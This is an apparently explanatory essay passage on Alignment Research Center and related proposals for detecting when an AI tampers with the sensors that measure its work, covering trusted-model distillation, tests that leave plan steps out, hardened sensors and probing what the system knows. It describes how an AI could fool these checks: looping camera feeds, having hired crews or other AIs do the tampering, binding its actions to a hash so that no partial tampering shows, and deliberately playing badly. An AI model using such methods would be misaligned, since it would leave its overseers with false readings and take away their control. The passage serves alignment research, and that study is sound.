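Some proposals avoid asking whether two explanations are the same. The simplest replaces the normal reason with the answers of a model that people already trust. Suppose T is a trusted model that reasons at great length, and U is a newer model that does the same tasks much faster but might betray its users once deployed. Let both answer only yes or no. An anomaly is a case where U's answer differs from the one T would have given. ARC calls this setup safe distillation.

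This definition doesn't require counting mechanisms. Nothing is wrong if U finds a new way to reach T's answer. An honest defence against nanobots raises no alarm as long as T would have approved it.

Running T on every case would make U pointless, so ARC wants a detector that takes no longer than U. That could be possible, because U learned to solve the same problems and may contain the information needed to predict T's answer. According to Matolcsi, the rough plan was to look for circuits in U that play the same role as parts of T, and use them to work out what U would output if it were honest.

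Matolcsi doubts that such correspondences exist, and gives chess as an extreme example. Let T be minimax, which examines every possible continuation and assumes each player always makes the best move. With 30 legal moves in each position, looking ten moves ahead means examining 30¹⁰ sequences, or about 590 trillion. Let U be a strong chess program that chooses quickly. The two often pick the same move, but he can't imagine matching U's activations to parts of T's search. So he sees no way to use T to detect when U plays badly on purpose.

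More realistic pairs have the same problem. T might write out a long chain of thought while U answers in a single pass through its network. If T can also search the internet or consult people, an explanation of why the two agree has to include facts about what T will find or be told. Matolcsi concludes that having T makes the question clearer without making it much easier to answer.

The proposal avoids the counting problem as a definition, but the problem returns with the detector, because to say that a circuit in U plays "the same role" as a step in T, we need to know how much two mechanisms may differ and still match. The definition also covers only tasks for which a trustworthy T exists. In the vault example, T would have to detect a successful theft even when the plan is too complicated for people to follow.

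### Half-finished tampering

Another proposal relies on the different results of leaving a plan unfinished. If an honest defence fails, the diamond disappears and every camera shows that it is gone, but if an attempt to fake the footage fails halfway, the cameras may disagree.

Suppose two cameras watch a diamond, and a robber will steal it unless something stops him. The honest plan is to lock the door and bar the window, because he can get in if either is open. The other plan is to let him take the diamond and loop both camera feeds. We use the predictor to work out what the cameras would show if the system carried out only some of the steps.

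| Steps carried out | Camera 1 | Camera 2 | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the door and bar the window | Diamond | Diamond | Yes |
| Only lock the door | Empty | Empty | Yes |
| Only bar the window | Empty | Empty | Yes |
| Loop both feeds | Diamond | Diamond | Yes |
| Only loop feed 1 | Diamond | Empty | No |
| Only loop feed 2 | Empty | Diamond | No |

Both plans give identical readings when complete, but only the second can make the cameras disagree when we leave out a step. We don't need to know whether barring a window is a new reason for the diamond to be safe. The nanobot defence passes too, because if half the swarm is missing, the robber takes the diamond and both cameras show an empty pedestal.

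The number of partial plans doubles with each added step, so a plan with 50 steps has 2⁵⁰, or about 1.1 quadrillion. Matolcsi raises this objection but expects that some efficient search would work. If each loop has its own steps and fails when any of them is missing, it is enough to leave out one step at a time, which takes only 50 forecasts.

Removing steps isn't enough if a single step corrupts both cameras. The system might hire people or build another AI to do the tampering. Both cameras then show a fake image with that step in place and the truth once it is removed. A glass fake causes a similar problem, because if we remove the step of putting it on the pedestal, both cameras show that the diamond is gone. To expose the fake, we would have to change a step instead, for example by making the glass too light for a pressure plate.

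Some tampering might have no clumsy versions to find. In ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, an AI first commits to a hash of its next 50,000 actions. A hash is a short code computed from data, and almost any change to the data changes the code. The AI then installs a device that cuts the power to its motors if its actions don't match the hash. If we alter a single action, the device stops the AI and no tampering takes place. A more realistic case is a chaotic environment, where changing one early action might make the later ones impossible.

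A second tamperer causes the opposite mistake. Suppose the robber plans to steal the diamond and loop both feeds, and an honest AI guards the diamond and each camera. If we keep only its protection of camera 1, the robber takes the diamond. Camera 1 shows an empty pedestal while camera 2 shows the robber's recording. The readings disagree, so the test flags the honest plan. ARC acknowledges this weakness and has no solution yet. Roger and colleagues add that a detector that could distinguish such protection from successful tampering might let developers train an AI to defend its own measurements.

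Roger and colleagues base their most promising technique, probing for evidence of tampering, on the idea that failed attempts leave traces, though they doubt whether the idea is fully coherent. They think failed attempts leave traces in the vault and story datasets but not in the text properties and function correctness datasets. In the text properties data, measurements can disagree by chance without any tampering. The technique also beat the simple detectors on that dataset, so its success can't be due only to traces of failed tampering. A system rewarded during training for good readings will also produce few failed attempts to learn from. Roger and colleagues suggest that people could stage partial tampering, or that developers could train a copy of the system to attempt it in a safer environment.

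ARC proposes to handle the hired crew case by deleting parts of the explanation instead of steps in the plan. The explanation would include "the crew will loop feed 1" and "the crew will loop feed 2", and leaving out either one would make the cameras disagree. Matolcsi never understood how this is supposed to work. An honest defence also depends on gravity staying constant, and he has no idea whether deleting that assumption would make the forecast incoherent.

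The fragility test escapes the counting problem when we delete physical steps, but not when we delete parts of an explanation, because the result then depends on how somebody has divided the explanation, as it does in ARC's test with ε. Matolcsi is more hopeful about cruder experiments in which researchers add noise to a model's activations and look for signs of deception, but those experiments don't need ARC's explanations.

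### Making tampering harder than the task

Developers might avoid classifying readings by making the sensors so hard to corrupt that doing the task is easier. In Xu's example with five levers, building the wall costs $3 and faking both readings costs $2. If stronger casings doubled the price of the last two levers, the fake would cost $4, and a search for the cheapest plan would select the wall. But how hard the sensors must be to corrupt depends on the task. If only a $5 wall can stop the next robber, faking the readings becomes the cheaper plan again.

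In the Alignment Research Center's discussion of indistinguishable mechanisms, Christiano gives several reasons for hope. Other AI systems could help people build sensors and find their weaknesses. People could examine the records of a particular plan and reject it if anything looked odd in a way that could have been avoided, so they wouldn't need an instrument that always detects a rebellion. They could also watch for attempts to have someone else do the tampering.

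But more sensors are not always enough. Suppose the owner hides some cameras whose readings the predictor never has to forecast. ARC worries that a reporter could infer where these cameras are from the owner's past behaviour, predict their readings too, and report what a person would conclude from all the readings.

Experiments carried out afterwards may also mislead. Suppose an investigator needs N steps to undo and reveal tampering that took 10N + 100 steps. Simple tampering of 200 steps can then be revealed in 10, while tampering of 3,100 steps takes 300 to reveal. But an experimenter could enter an honest vault and create equally suspicious evidence from scratch in 200 steps. If we judge a vault by how quickly an experiment can make it look suspicious, the vault with 3,100 steps of tampering looks safer than the honest one.

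Christiano has two larger worries. The first is about what counts as a sensor reading for the predictor. If a reading is whatever ends up in a dataset in a data centre, a successful rebellion could change every reading retroactively, however strong the cameras were. This is Craver's boundary problem again, since somebody has to decide where the sensor ends. The second is that the most capable systems would still select tampering whenever they could, and only the balance of physical power would prevent it. Hardening removes the need to count explanations while the defences hold, but it gives no way to recognise tampering that gets through.

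### Relying on what the system knows

A weaker kind of hardening would prevent only accidental tampering. If random actions almost never corrupt the sensors, a system that does corrupt them is probably trying to. Christiano suggests that the part of the system that proposes actions, the proposer, might then be able to tell deliberate tampering from an honest attempt, even if the predictor can't. The main obstacle he sees is that the proposer might find successful plans without distinguishing how they succeed, just as the predictor might forecast their success also without distinguishing how.

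The simple action of building an outside agent that wants to tamper seems to defeat any such defence. Christiano doesn't think this is decisive. If the outside agent has to tamper deliberately, the same argument may apply to it, and some efficient procedure for recognising its tampering would then exist.

Christiano's more general idea of detecting any tampering that the AI knows about requires a definition of knowledge. If knowing about a theft means having a different explanation for the forecast, we again have to count explanations, and Kumar's objection applies in full. Christiano also considers defining knowledge in terms of the ability to answer certain questions honestly. Developers could monitor how hard it is for the AI to answer them and treat an increase in difficulty as a warning.

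This second definition doesn't require a count, but people would need to know when an answer is honest. Roger and colleagues note that asking a language model trained to follow instructions would solve at least some of their datasets. They don't expect this to work when a model can learn more from the raw data than people can. Such a model, if asked whether there is a diamond, is likely to answer whether people would think there is one.
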